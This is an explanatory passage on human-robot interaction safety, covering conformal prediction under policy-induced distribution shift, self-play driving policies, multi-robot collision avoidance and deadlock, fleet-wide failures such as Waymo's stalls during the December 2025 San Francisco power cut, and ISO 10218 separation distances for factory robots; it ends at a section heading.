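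Remy and colleagues tested the method on recordings of pairs of people swapping lanes in a driving simulator. When a faster car came from behind and overtook, the model learned that the slower car took more of the responsibility. When the cars started side by side at the same speed, either driver might go first, and the model learned that they were equally responsible in every situation. This result averages over pairs in which one driver gave way and pairs in which the other did, so it doesn't help a robot decide who should go first when two cars are level at a merge. Remy and colleagues suggest a probabilistic version that could represent both outcomes, but the robot would still have to find out which one the other driver intended.

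## Do guarantees learned from data hold once the robot changes how people behave?

The guarantees described so far depend on limits that someone has to choose, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. A robot can instead base its safety margin on how wrong its forecasts have been. Conformal prediction does this by using held-out data to put a region around a forecast that is guaranteed to contain the actual outcome with a chosen probability. It works with any forecasting model and doesn't require knowing the distribution of the errors. However, the held-out data come from people who were responding to an earlier version of the robot.

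### Ninety-nine runs and a radius

Suppose a car forecasts where a pedestrian will walk over the next five seconds. Its engineers record 99 runs that they did not use to build the forecasting model. For each run, they note the largest distance at any moment between the forecast and the pedestrian's actual position. Suppose the 90th smallest of these 99 errors is 0.5 metres. If they draw a tube with a radius of 0.5 metres around the next forecast, the pedestrian will stay inside it for the whole five seconds with a probability of at least 90%.

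The proof starts with the 100 errors recorded after the next run. If every ordering of the runs is equally likely, the new error has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and then it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. With n runs and an error rate of α, the engineers take the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A smaller error rate requires more runs, and a rate of one in ten thousand requires at least 9,999.

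Runs are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs with the same kind of pedestrian and the same car satisfy this condition.

### How the radius changes the pedestrian

Suppose the engineers collected their 99 runs with a car that kept well away from pedestrians. With a radius of only 0.5 metres, the planner can now pass closer. Pedestrians respond by stepping aside, often by 0.9 metres, which takes them out of the tube, so the radius is now too small. If the engineers recalibrate and get a radius of 0.9 metres, the car keeps its distance again, pedestrians stop stepping aside, and the errors fall back to 0.5 metres, so the new radius is larger than it needs to be.

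This is a policy-induced distribution shift, a change in others' behavior caused by a change in the robot's policy. It breaks exchangeability because the new run differs systematically from the 99 old ones. A pedestrian who leaves the tube by stepping away from the car is in no danger, but the 90% figure no longer applies to anyone, including those who step toward it.

The shift in behavior can make a robot too cautious or not cautious enough, as Binny and Dixit (2025) found in *Who Moved My Distribution?*. They simulated agents crossing each other's paths and calibrated the robot's forecasts once, in advance. With two agents, the true position fell outside the forecast region in only 0.3% of forecasts, although the target allowed 15%. The regions were so large that the robot sometimes deadlocked with the other agent. With three agents, all using such regions, the true position fell outside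 the region in 40.4% of forecasts, against a target of 10%.

Their remedy is to recalibrate with data from the new planner and repeat until the radius settles. This gave miss rates of 12.4% with two agents and 11.0% with three, though the three-agent rate was still slightly above its target. Also retraining the forecasting model in each round reduced the rates to 4.1% and 7.1%. But the guarantee applies only once the process has settled, and it may not stay settled. With three agents and no retraining, the regions began to change again when the researchers ran more rounds.

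### Paying for the change in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, wanted a guarantee for every round, including those before the radius settles. Their method enlarges the radius by the most that a change of plan could move other people:

1. Start with a radius r that is large enough to be safe, and compute a plan for it.
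2. Carry out this plan many times, and calculate the radius q that conformal prediction gives for these runs.
3. Choose a new radius r′ that covers q plus the furthest that people's paths could shift when the plan changes.
4. Compute a plan for r′, and return to step 2.

Step 3 relies on a sensitivity bound:

largest shift in the pedestrian's path ≤ β × largest change in the car's actions

β depends on how far a change in the car's action moves the car, how strongly the pedestrian reacts, and whether small changes in the pedestrian's position grow or fade. Suppose the car's action is its speed and the plan has 50 steps of 0.1 seconds each. Changing the speed by 1 metre a second moves the car by up to 5 metres. If each of those metres changes the pedestrian's next step by at most 1 centimetre, the pedestrian's path can shift by up to 5 × 0.01 × 50 = 2.5 metres, so β is 2.5. If small changes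 in the pedestrian's position also grow by 5% a step, β is about 10.5.

The new plan depends on the new radius, which in turn depends on how much the plan changes. A computer can search for the smallest radius that works. A quicker method assumes that the plan changes by at most L for each metre of change in the radius. Then κ = βL is the furthest that people's paths can shift per metre of change in the radius, and the condition becomes

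r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). With r = 2 metres, q = 0.8 metres and κ = 0.25, the new radius is 1.04 metres, which is the calibrated 0.8 metres plus an allowance of 0.24 metres. If q is larger than r, the radius has to grow to (q − κr)/(1 − κ). This works only if κ is less than 1, because otherwise each metre added to the radius could move people by another metre or more.

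The radius is certain to settle only under the stricter condition that κ is less than 1/3. Suppose there is a radius that calibration would reproduce exactly. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance from that radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is less than 1 only under this condition. At κ = 0.25, the distance shrinks by at least a third each round.

The ordinary 90% guarantee is an average over all the sets of runs the engineers might have collected. With 99 runs, the share of runs that a particular radius covers typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore choose a higher-ranked error as the radius, which gives 95% confidence that it covers at least 90% of runs. With 1,000 runs, they take the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st. Their formula needs at least 150 runs.

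### A pedestrian and five quadcopters

In the first simulation, a car passed a pedestrian who was forecast to walk straight ahead at half a metre a second. The pedestrian also moved away from the car, more strongly as it came closer, but the researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the forecast. Over rounds of 1,000 runs each, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 metres, the plans became more efficient, and the pedestrian stayed inside the tube often enough to meet the 90% target.

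The other methods failed this test. When the researchers recalibrated in each round but left out the allowance for the change of plan, coverage (the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed in the tube) fell almost to zero in the early rounds. It recovered once the radius stopped changing. Methods that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54 metres, and their coverage also fell almost to zero.

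In the second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. The first calibration gave a radius of 1.31 metres, but the researchers had set κ to 0.6, so the radius fell from 8 metres to only 3.82 in the first round. By the fifth round it was 1.02 metres, with coverage above 90% throughout. A κ of 0.6 is above the limit of a third, so the convergence theorem does not explain why the radius settled. The theorem allows for rounds in which the radius grows, but when it only shrinks, the multiplier is at most 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75 here.

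The quadcopter study had no collisions, even with the methods that lacked the allowance, so it is not evidence that the allowance prevents them. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters reacted little to changes in the robot's policy because they had learned to fly among partners that all avoided collisions.

### Can anyone know the bound?

Engineers can calculate β for a simulated pedestrian because they wrote the pedestrian's equations. For real people they would have to estimate it from data, and an estimate based on past plans may be too low for a new one. The bound also assumes that people react gradually. At a merge, a driver either brakes or holds their speed, and if the car moves slightly earlier, the driver may switch from one to the other, which can shift their path by many metres. With a β large enough to cover such shifts, the robot could hardly change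 its plan.

The first plan must also be safe before there are any data about it. The researchers suggest starting with a very large radius, but in a narrow street there may be no plan that leaves so much room. Calibrating with real pedestrians over twenty rounds of 1,000 runs would also mean 20,000 encounters, and a guarantee with a 10% error rate would allow 2,000 of them to go wrong. The 95% confidence applies to each round separately. Over twenty rounds, the 5% chances of a faulty calibration could add up to 100%, so a guarantee for the whole process would need a stricter setting and more data.

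The third assumption is that the car follows an open-loop plan, fixed before the encounter starts. A later paper by the same team, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), extends the method to feedback controllers, but for errors in the robot's model of its own motion. In one example, the model has the effect of the controls reversed. During calibration, a fixed command moves the machine away from danger in every run. A safety filter based on those runs then issues commands that would move the machine away from danger under the model, but they actually drive it towards the danger.

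*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies the same correction to teams of cooperating robots. In a simulation of ground robots and drones moving in formation past obstacles, leaving out the allowance reduced coverage below the 90% target and led to more collisions. The bound is easier to justify for such a team because engineers designed every member. In another simulation, where drones carried a load together, the researchers derived the bound from the controllers' equations. They then checked it by repeating the mission with identical random events but different safety margins, which is impossible for an encounter with a person.

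Some methods avoid the bound by adjusting the region during operation, widening it after a miss and narrowing it after a success. This handles any kind of shift, but it controls only the long-run average of misses. A robot could meet a 10% target while missing in nearly every difficult encounter if easy ones were common enough.

### Calibrating with people who never met the robot

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) uses a related technique that limits the average size of an error instead of how often errors occur. Its safety filter adds a margin that grows when people are hard to predict. The researchers trained their model of people on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present. The model takes in the positions and speeds of everyone nearby, so in simulation it treats the robot as one more pedestrian.

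In 500 simulated crossings of a crowd, the robot collided in 3.0% when its filter adapted the safety margin, compared with 10.2% when the margin was fixed and 38.8% with an ordinary filter that ignored uncertainty about people. It reached its goal in 84.8% of crossings with the adaptive margin and 31.6% with the fixed one. These results are good evidence that adapting the margin helps when people behave like the model, but we can infer little from them about people who treat a robot differently from a pedestrian, as the block-builders in Michigan may have done when they reached around their robot.

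The researchers acknowledge that the robot missed its 99% safety target and that a distribution shift would make the method perform worse. The target is also weaker than it sounds because it applies to each time step separately. If the steps are independent, a 1% chance of a violation at each step means a 55% chance of at least one violation over 80 steps, or eight seconds.

A model that includes people's reactions should be less affected by a change in the robot's policy. Börve and colleagues, whose planner is designed for the worst distribution near its estimate, learn how the probability of each human decision depends on the positions and speeds of both vehicles. If the car starts to approach crossings faster, the model can predict that fewer drivers will pull out. But Börve and colleagues bound only the model's average error over the situations in the training data. A new policy may take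 the car into situations that were rare in those data, where the error could be much larger. The method also assumes that engineers know how a driver moves after each decision, so only the choice between braking and driving on is uncertain.

### Why a good test result may not carry over

A test also measures the crash rate of only one policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave this as their reason for distrusting simulators. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator predicts one policy's crash probability to within one in a billion. They then switch to a new policy that, with probability one in a hundred million, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. Because the old policy never did this, the simulator could be accurate for that policy without modeling the drivers' confusion. It would then miss a risk ten times its proven margin of error.

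This argument means that engineers cannot assume a validated simulator will be accurate for a new policy, though it may be. A small change of policy is less likely to provoke unmodelled reactions.

Replaying recorded traffic avoids having to model people, but the recorded people cannot react. Suppose the original car drove at 15 metres a second, with another car following 15 metres behind at the same speed. If the planner under test slows to 12 metres a second, the recorded car drives into it five seconds later, although a real driver would have braked. Replay can also make a planner look safer than it is. If a recorded driver made room because the original car had signalled, the gap still opens when the planner under test moves over without signalling.

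Adding simulated reactions does not necessarily make a test more realistic. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), the path that the human driver took scored 94 out of 100 on the nuPlan benchmark among replayed traffic, but 80 among simulated cars that reacted by a fixed formula. The human had driven well among the real traffic, and the simulated cars moved differently.

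*Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a planner's results can depend on whether people react. In each run, a robot crossed a 12-metre square with 20 simulated pedestrians, who all avoided one another. The pedestrians also avoided the robot in one condition and ignored it in the other, much as recorded pedestrians do. The table shows how often each planner reached its goal in 1,250 runs per condition.

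| Planner | Pedestrians ignore the robot | Pedestrians react |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with pedestrians who ignore it | 97.2% | 100% |
| Trained with pedestrians who react | 59.5% | 99.2% |
| Trained with both kinds | 91.9% | 99.5% |
| CrowdNav++, an earlier learned planner | 79.2% | 94.2% |
| BRNE, which computes a Nash equilibrium | 23.0% | 86.8% |

The planner trained with reactive pedestrians does better than CrowdNav++ when people react and worse when they do not, so the choice of test can reverse a ranking. The most cautious planner has the highest success rate in both tests, but among reactive pedestrians it travelled 16.2 metres on average, compared with 10.7 metres for the planner trained with reactive pedestrians.

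Santjoko and colleagues get most of both advantages by estimating which pedestrians are reacting to the robot and driving more cautiously near those who are not. Their robot succeeded in 95.5% of runs when pedestrians ignored it. When they reacted, it succeeded in 99.3% and its path averaged 11.0 metres. The estimates were right 84.8% of the time in simulation and 73.0% of the time on recordings of real people near a moving robot, with the second figure giving equal weight to the group that avoided the robot and the group that did not. In trials with a physical robot, the researchers supplied the correct labels for who was reacting, so they have not yet tested the estimates and the planner together outside simulation.

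### Learning to drive among copies of itself

In self-play, a driving policy learns by trial and error in a simulator where the other road users run the same policy. The others therefore change their behaviour whenever the policy changes, which solves one problem with fixed recordings. But they may not change it in the way people would.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes a driving policy trained through self-play in Apple's simulator GIGAFLOW. The policy learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, almost four times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A single computer with eight graphics processors could simulate 42 years of driving per hour. The policy never saw human driving during training, yet it achieved the best results at the time on three driving benchmarks, including tests based on recorded traffic. In simulation, it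 averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

The benchmark results are evidence that the policy can work with road users other than its own copies. However, these benchmarks use recorded or simulated traffic, which has the weaknesses already described, and the figure of 17.5 years depends on how the simulated road users behave. Apple's researchers varied these road users' vehicles and preferences, so that some drove more aggressively than others, but all of them used the same underlying policy. Such a population could settle on a convention, for example that the car on the left goes first when two are level at a merge, which would work in training but fail with a driver who had never learned it.

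*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) used the method to create traffic for testing other planners. Its agents trained on scenes from Waymo's recordings, using a single graphics processor. In 10,000 new scenes, they reached 99.8% of their goals, and fewer than 0.8% crashed or left the road. The scenes last about nine seconds, so a rate of 0.8% would mean an incident about every 19 minutes of driving for each agent. That may be acceptable for simulated traffic but is far too often for a car on the road.

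Researchers have also tried to make agents trained by self-play act more like people. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards agents for actions that are likely under a model trained on human driving. On a Waymo benchmark for realistic traffic, its agents performed about as well as agents that only imitate people, and ran up to ten times faster. But recordings of human drivers mostly show how they treat one another. In the study of cut-ins, drivers typically left smaller gaps ahead of Waymo cars than ahead of human drivers, so a simulator based on such recordings could overestimate the room people will leave a driverless car.

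## What happens when many robots and people share the same space?

A robot in the middle of a corridor with a door at each end can avoid a person who rushes in through one door by leaving through the other. A safe set computed against a person at either end alone therefore includes the robot's position, even though the robot has no way out if people rush in from both ends at once.

Most of the guarantees described so far cover one robot and one other agent. Combining them does not necessarily make a group safe, because a state can be safe against each agent separately but not against all of them at once. Control theorists call such states leaky corners. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with simulated air taxis, which turn slowly and cannot stop in mid-air. A safety filter kept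 two aircraft apart, but three came closer than the required distance even though every pair started inside its own safe set and all three tried to avoid one another.

How to find the leaky corners without solving the whole problem again is still an open question. The safe set for two air taxis has five variables and took up to an hour to compute on a graphics processor. A third aircraft adds four variables.

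### Deciding who avoids whom

One remedy is to assign each vehicle another vehicle to avoid. *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (Chen, Shih and Tomlin, 2016) starts from the fact that a vehicle can be sure of avoiding one other vehicle, whatever that vehicle does. Only one vehicle in each pair needs to do the avoiding, so three vehicles can cover all three of their pairs if the first avoids the second, the second avoids the third, and the third avoids the first. The paper proves that this keeps all three safe, provided each starts out able to avoid the one assigned to it. Four vehicles form six pairs but can cover only four of them, so the guarantee does not extend beyond three vehicles.

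In 200 simulations with three vehicles, every vehicle reached its target without entering another's danger zone. The researchers compared this with a simpler rule, under which each vehicle avoided whichever vehicle threatened it most. In one run under that rule, the first and third vehicles avoided each other while the second closed in on the third. The second and third then avoided each other while the first closed in, and this pattern continued until they entered one another's danger zones.

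*Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (2021) extends this kind of guarantee to any number of vehicles by dividing them into teams. Choi and colleagues instead try to prevent conflicts among more than two aircraft. An aircraft can stay safe if at most one neighbour is close enough to endanger it in the worst case, because it can coordinate with that neighbour while the rest keep their distance. They trained a policy to keep aircraft spread out this way and used a safety filter to handle the most urgent pair.

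In 25 simulated runs with eight drones, no two drones were too close at any recorded moment, compared with about 9% of moments for two earlier methods. With 16 air taxis on two crossing routes, journeys took a third less time than with a policy trained without the safety filter, but near-collisions were about equally common. The safety condition protects an aircraft from its neighbours but not the neighbours from one another, so the formal guarantee still covers only pairs.

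In *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), each robot keeps a safe set and replaces it only if the new set does not overlap any other robot's. If the sets start out separate, they stay separate, regardless of the number of robots. This method requires the robots to know one another's sets, but pedestrians have no such sets to share.

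Robots that use control barrier functions can face safety conditions that no single action satisfies. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) divides responsibility among the robots to leave the worst-placed one as much room as possible. In simulation, this cut the share of steps with no valid action from about 50% to 6.2%. The number of runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24 out of 160, so 15% of runs still had one.

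### Each robot takes half

*Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (van den Berg, Guy and colleagues, 2011) introduced optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a widely used way for many robots to avoid one another without communicating. ORCA fixes a problem with an older method, in which each robot assumed the others would keep their current velocities.

Suppose two round robots, each 1 metre wide and moving at 1 metre a second, approach each other almost head-on, with their centres 4 metres apart. To miss each other, they need to change their relative velocity by about 0.5 metres a second, mostly sideways. Under the older method, each robot makes the whole change, so together they make twice the change needed. At the next step, each calculates that the other's swerve is enough on its own and returns to its straight course. This puts them back on a collision course, so they both swerve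 again, and they weave from side to side as they approach.

ORCA has each robot make half the change. The relative velocities that would cause a collision within a chosen time, such as five seconds, form a cone with a rounded tip. If the current relative velocity is inside the cone, let u be the shortest arrow from it to the edge, and let n be the direction of that arrow. Robot A, which is moving at velocity v_A, must then choose a new velocity v that satisfies

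(v − (v_A + ½u)) · n ≥ 0

So A has to make at least half of the change u, and the other robot has to make at least half of it in the opposite direction. In the example, each swerves by 0.25 metres a second and they just miss.

A robot with several neighbours has one such condition for each of them. Among the velocities that satisfy every condition, it chooses the one closest to its preferred velocity. If all the robots can do this, no two of them will collide within the chosen time. The pairwise conditions are enough to protect the whole group because each robot satisfies all of its conditions with a single velocity. In a dense crowd, there may be no such velocity. ORCA then chooses the velocity that breaks the conditions least, and the guarantee no longer holds. The basic method also assumes that robots can change velocity instantly.

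If a robot leaves half of the change needed to avoid a collision to an approaching person, and the person doesn't make it, the robot's first swerve is too small. Their centres would pass about half a metre apart instead of the metre they need. At each later update, the robot makes half of the remaining change. At ten updates a second, it makes about 97% of the original change within half a second. By then the distance between them has shrunk from 4 metres to about 3, so avoiding the person requires a larger change. If the person steps towards the same side as the robot at 0.25 metres a second, they cancel its first swerve completely.

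The robot could make the whole change whenever it meets a person. But if the person does the same, the weaving can return, so the robot still needs some idea of what the person will do.

### When every robot is safe and none moves

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass. Once they are at the minimum distance, each planner still proposes moving forward, but each safety filter keeps its robot still. This is a deadlock, in which every filter's condition holds but neither robot reaches its goal. It differs from the freezing of a single robot because both planners continue to propose moving forward.

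Qi and colleagues cite reports of several driverless cars from the same company getting stuck together at narrow junctions and in parking lots. As in the merge, cars with identical software may have nothing that assigns them different roles.

A convention can break the symmetry if it gives the agents different roles. Giving way to the vehicle on the right works for two cars at a crossing, but if four cars arrive at once from four directions, each has a car on its right and all four wait. A ranking, such as by vehicle number, prevents this deadlock, but it helps only if everyone knows and follows it. Qi and colleagues make the same objection to fixed priorities in general, and add that communication, the other obvious solution, is vulnerable to delays and to differences between the systems involved.

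Robots can also break a deadlock by choosing at random. If two robots each toss a coin every second to decide whether to back up, exactly one backs up 50% of the time, so the deadlock lasts two seconds on average. With four robots at a crossing where only one may go, coin tosses select exactly one robot 25% of the time. If each robot instead goes with a probability of one in four, this rises to 42%. The safety filters have to stay on throughout so that if two robots go at once, they stop again rather than collide.

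Robots can also keep moving without making progress towards their targets. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations of the simpler rule, two of eight vehicles alternated between avoiding each other and turning back towards their targets, and got further and further away from those targets.

### A small slowdown that grows

In a line of cars, a small slowdown can grow as it passes from car to car, even if each driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. When the leader slows, the car behind reacts a little late and the gap shrinks. To restore the gap, that car has to drop below the leader's speed for a while, and the next car may have to slow even more. If each car amplifies a speed dip by 10%, a dip of 2 metres a second grows to 2 × 1.1¹⁰ = 5.2 metres a second after ten cars. In traffic moving at 20 metres a second, the 25th car would have to stop.

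A line of vehicles is string unstable if disturbances grow as they pass along it. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, can cause this. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* (2020), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and concluded that all seven systems were string unstable. Systems in newer cars may behave differently.

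An automated car can also make traffic smoother by slowing down gently and letting the gap ahead absorb the change. Suppose one car in every ten reduces a dip in speed by 60%, while the other nine each amplify it by 10%. Together, the ten cars shrink the dip slightly, to 0.4 × 1.1⁹ = 0.94 of its original size.

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2018), Stern, Cui and colleagues had more than 20 cars drive round a circular track, where stop-and-go waves appeared without any obstacle to cause them. Controlling the speed of just one car damped the waves. Drivers could not change lanes on the track, but on a motorway they may cut into the gap that the controlled car leaves. In 2022, researchers tested the idea in rush-hour traffic with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville.

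In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) simulated automated cars that nudge human drivers into other positions. The automated cars can then drive close together, which fits more traffic onto the road. In theory, each car could plan its influence on several drivers at once, but this takes too much computation, so each car planned its influence on one driver and treated everyone else's actions as fixed.

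### Many cars with one policy

Cars that run the same policy may all make the same mistake at once, unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes at different times. Suppose each of 100 cars has a 1% chance of stalling in any given hour. If the stalls are independent, an average of one car stalls per hour, and the chance that ten or more stall in the same hour is less than one in a million. If a shared fault makes all the cars stall together, the average is still one per hour, but all 100 stall in about one hour out of every 100, which could block a city.

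Such a fleet can also overload its remote support staff. If they can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars send 110, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes three minutes to reach the front. A test with one car would not reveal this problem, because that car would get its answer promptly.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. Its cars crossed more than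 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and for the first few hours they had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above usual. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

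The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion and erratic driving by others, so it does not measure how many cars were stuck waiting for confirmation.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight that day, compared with six the Saturday before. The busiest period was 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire department unit on its way to a fire. One city transit vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes.

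Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The city was already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. It also believes its records miss many incidents because staff put their normal duties first.

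Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, the company explained that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. The surge therefore left cars waiting and made it harder for the city to get them moved.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits Waymo's account, in which each car followed a cautious rule that works well when answers come quickly. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, the operator may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if its system treats each car as independent.

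Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. This reduces the load on remote staff, but the cars then handle more dark junctions without human confirmation, and the whole fleet would share any flaw in how they do so.

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that needed to be addressed in the commission's current rulemaking. SFMTA disagreed and asked regulators to require emergency plans that become more demanding as fleets grow. It also wants Waymo to disclose where its cars stopped and for how long, because the city cannot otherwise tell whether they were near fire stations or evacuation routes.

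Several fleets have had similar trouble since. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Around 4 July, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets there during a storm, and Waymo paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

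Three Waymo cars entered a construction closure before California's freeway ban, which may be another example of a shared error. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into such zones. Later that month, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over how they handled closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. According to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the remedy was a software update, so the company could correct the whole fleet without taking the cars off the road.

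## How are factory and home robots kept safe around people?

Factory managers decide who may come near a robot, train those people and keep the layout the same from day to day. Nobody has this control on a city street. The safety rules for factory robots therefore need only a crude model of people. For example, two of the rules don't require the robot to work out what a worker wants. One assumes that the worker may walk straight at the robot at any moment, and the other assumes that the robot will sometimes hit someone.

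### The factory standard

The main standard is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 is for companies that make robots. Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that install a robot with its gripper, workpieces and program. The 2011 edition listed four ways for people and robots to work together but gave few details. In 2016, ISO published a separate technical specification, TS 15066, to explain them:

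- **Monitored stop:** the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space.
- **Hand guiding:** the robot moves only as a person leads it.
- **Speed and separation monitoring:** the robot slows down or stops as a person approaches.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch people, but not hard enough to injure them.

The 2025 edition made most of this guidance part of the standard. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the texts and found that the separation distance formula is now in a binding annex. The contact limits kept their old values and are still formally non-binding, but the binding text refers integrators to them and requires force and pressure measurements. Integrators must also assess contact with the face and head separately. According to Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More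 Explicit*, Part 1 now requires more than twenty safety functions, up from a few, and the old edition will lapse in spring 2027.

The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". In the introduction to Part 2, ISO (2025) explains that collaboration depends on the application and not on the robot alone. For example, an arm that is harmless when it moves a sponge may be dangerous when it moves a knife.

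### Keeping far enough away

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be able to stop before an approaching person reaches it. The minimum distance is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + d_s + C + Z

The first term is the distance the person covers at speed v_h while the robot reacts (t_r) and stops (t_s). The second is the distance the robot travels at speed v_r before it begins to brake, and d_s is its stopping distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the zone before the sensors detect it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

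Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot moving at 1 metre a second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. C and Z are 0.1 metres each. The minimum distance is then

0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 1.09 metres

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance. The table shows how the distance changes with the robot's speed if the braking rate stays the same.

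| Robot speed | Time to stop | Stopping distance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.04 m | 0.69 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.30 s | 0.15 m | 1.09 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.60 s | 0.60 m | 2.12 m |

This is a form of passive safety, since the robot will be at rest if the person reaches it. The formula doesn't depend on the person's goals, so it gives the same result whether a worker is reaching for a part or leaving for lunch. It also remains valid if workers learn the robot's habits and start to walk closer to it. This only makes the robot stop more often, whereas it can invalidate a guarantee based on past behaviour.

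The guarantee depends on walking speed. Someone running at 3 metres a second covers 1.2 metres while the robot reacts and stops, which raises the minimum distance to 1.65 metres. A robot that starts to stop when a person is 1.09 metres away could still be moving when the runner reaches it. Managers can forbid running in a factory, which is one reason the rule works better there than it would in a playground.

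### What the distance costs

A robot that assumes everyone nearby is walking towards it will often slow down for people who aren't approaching. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. The respondents named TS 15066 most often.

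In the workplaces that Bajrami and colleagues studied, a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. The robot slows down gradually as someone crosses the outer zone, and stops if they enter the inner one. A large inner zone allows the robot to move fast, but it may extend into a walkway where passers-by keep stopping the robot. A small one causes fewer stops, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder, and it may not be able to brake hard with a heavy load. Neither the largest nor the smallest permitted zone is necessarily the most productive.

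The best zone size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the robot is installed. The researchers therefore put a camera in each of two working factory cells and recorded where people went over several shifts. They replayed these movements against different zones, counted the stops each zone would have caused, and weighed the time lost to stops against the time lost to lower speeds. In one cell, they recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. For the robot in the worked example, the same change would lower the top speed from about 1.67 to 1.37 metres a second, so it would save time overall only if the robot then stopped much less often.

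Output rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. The researchers call their figures indicative, because two cells are too few to generalise from. Replaying old movements also assumes that people will walk the same way around a smaller zone. If they don't, the robot may stop more often than predicted, but it will be just as safe, because every zone the program considers satisfies the distance formula. The camera does not control the robot, and a safety engineer reviews each recommendation before anyone applies it.

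Even so, the researchers could not find a third company willing to try the system. Firms worried about data protection and were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its tests, because any change would require a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues suggest choosing the zone during planning instead, before the robot goes into service.

### Making contact harmless

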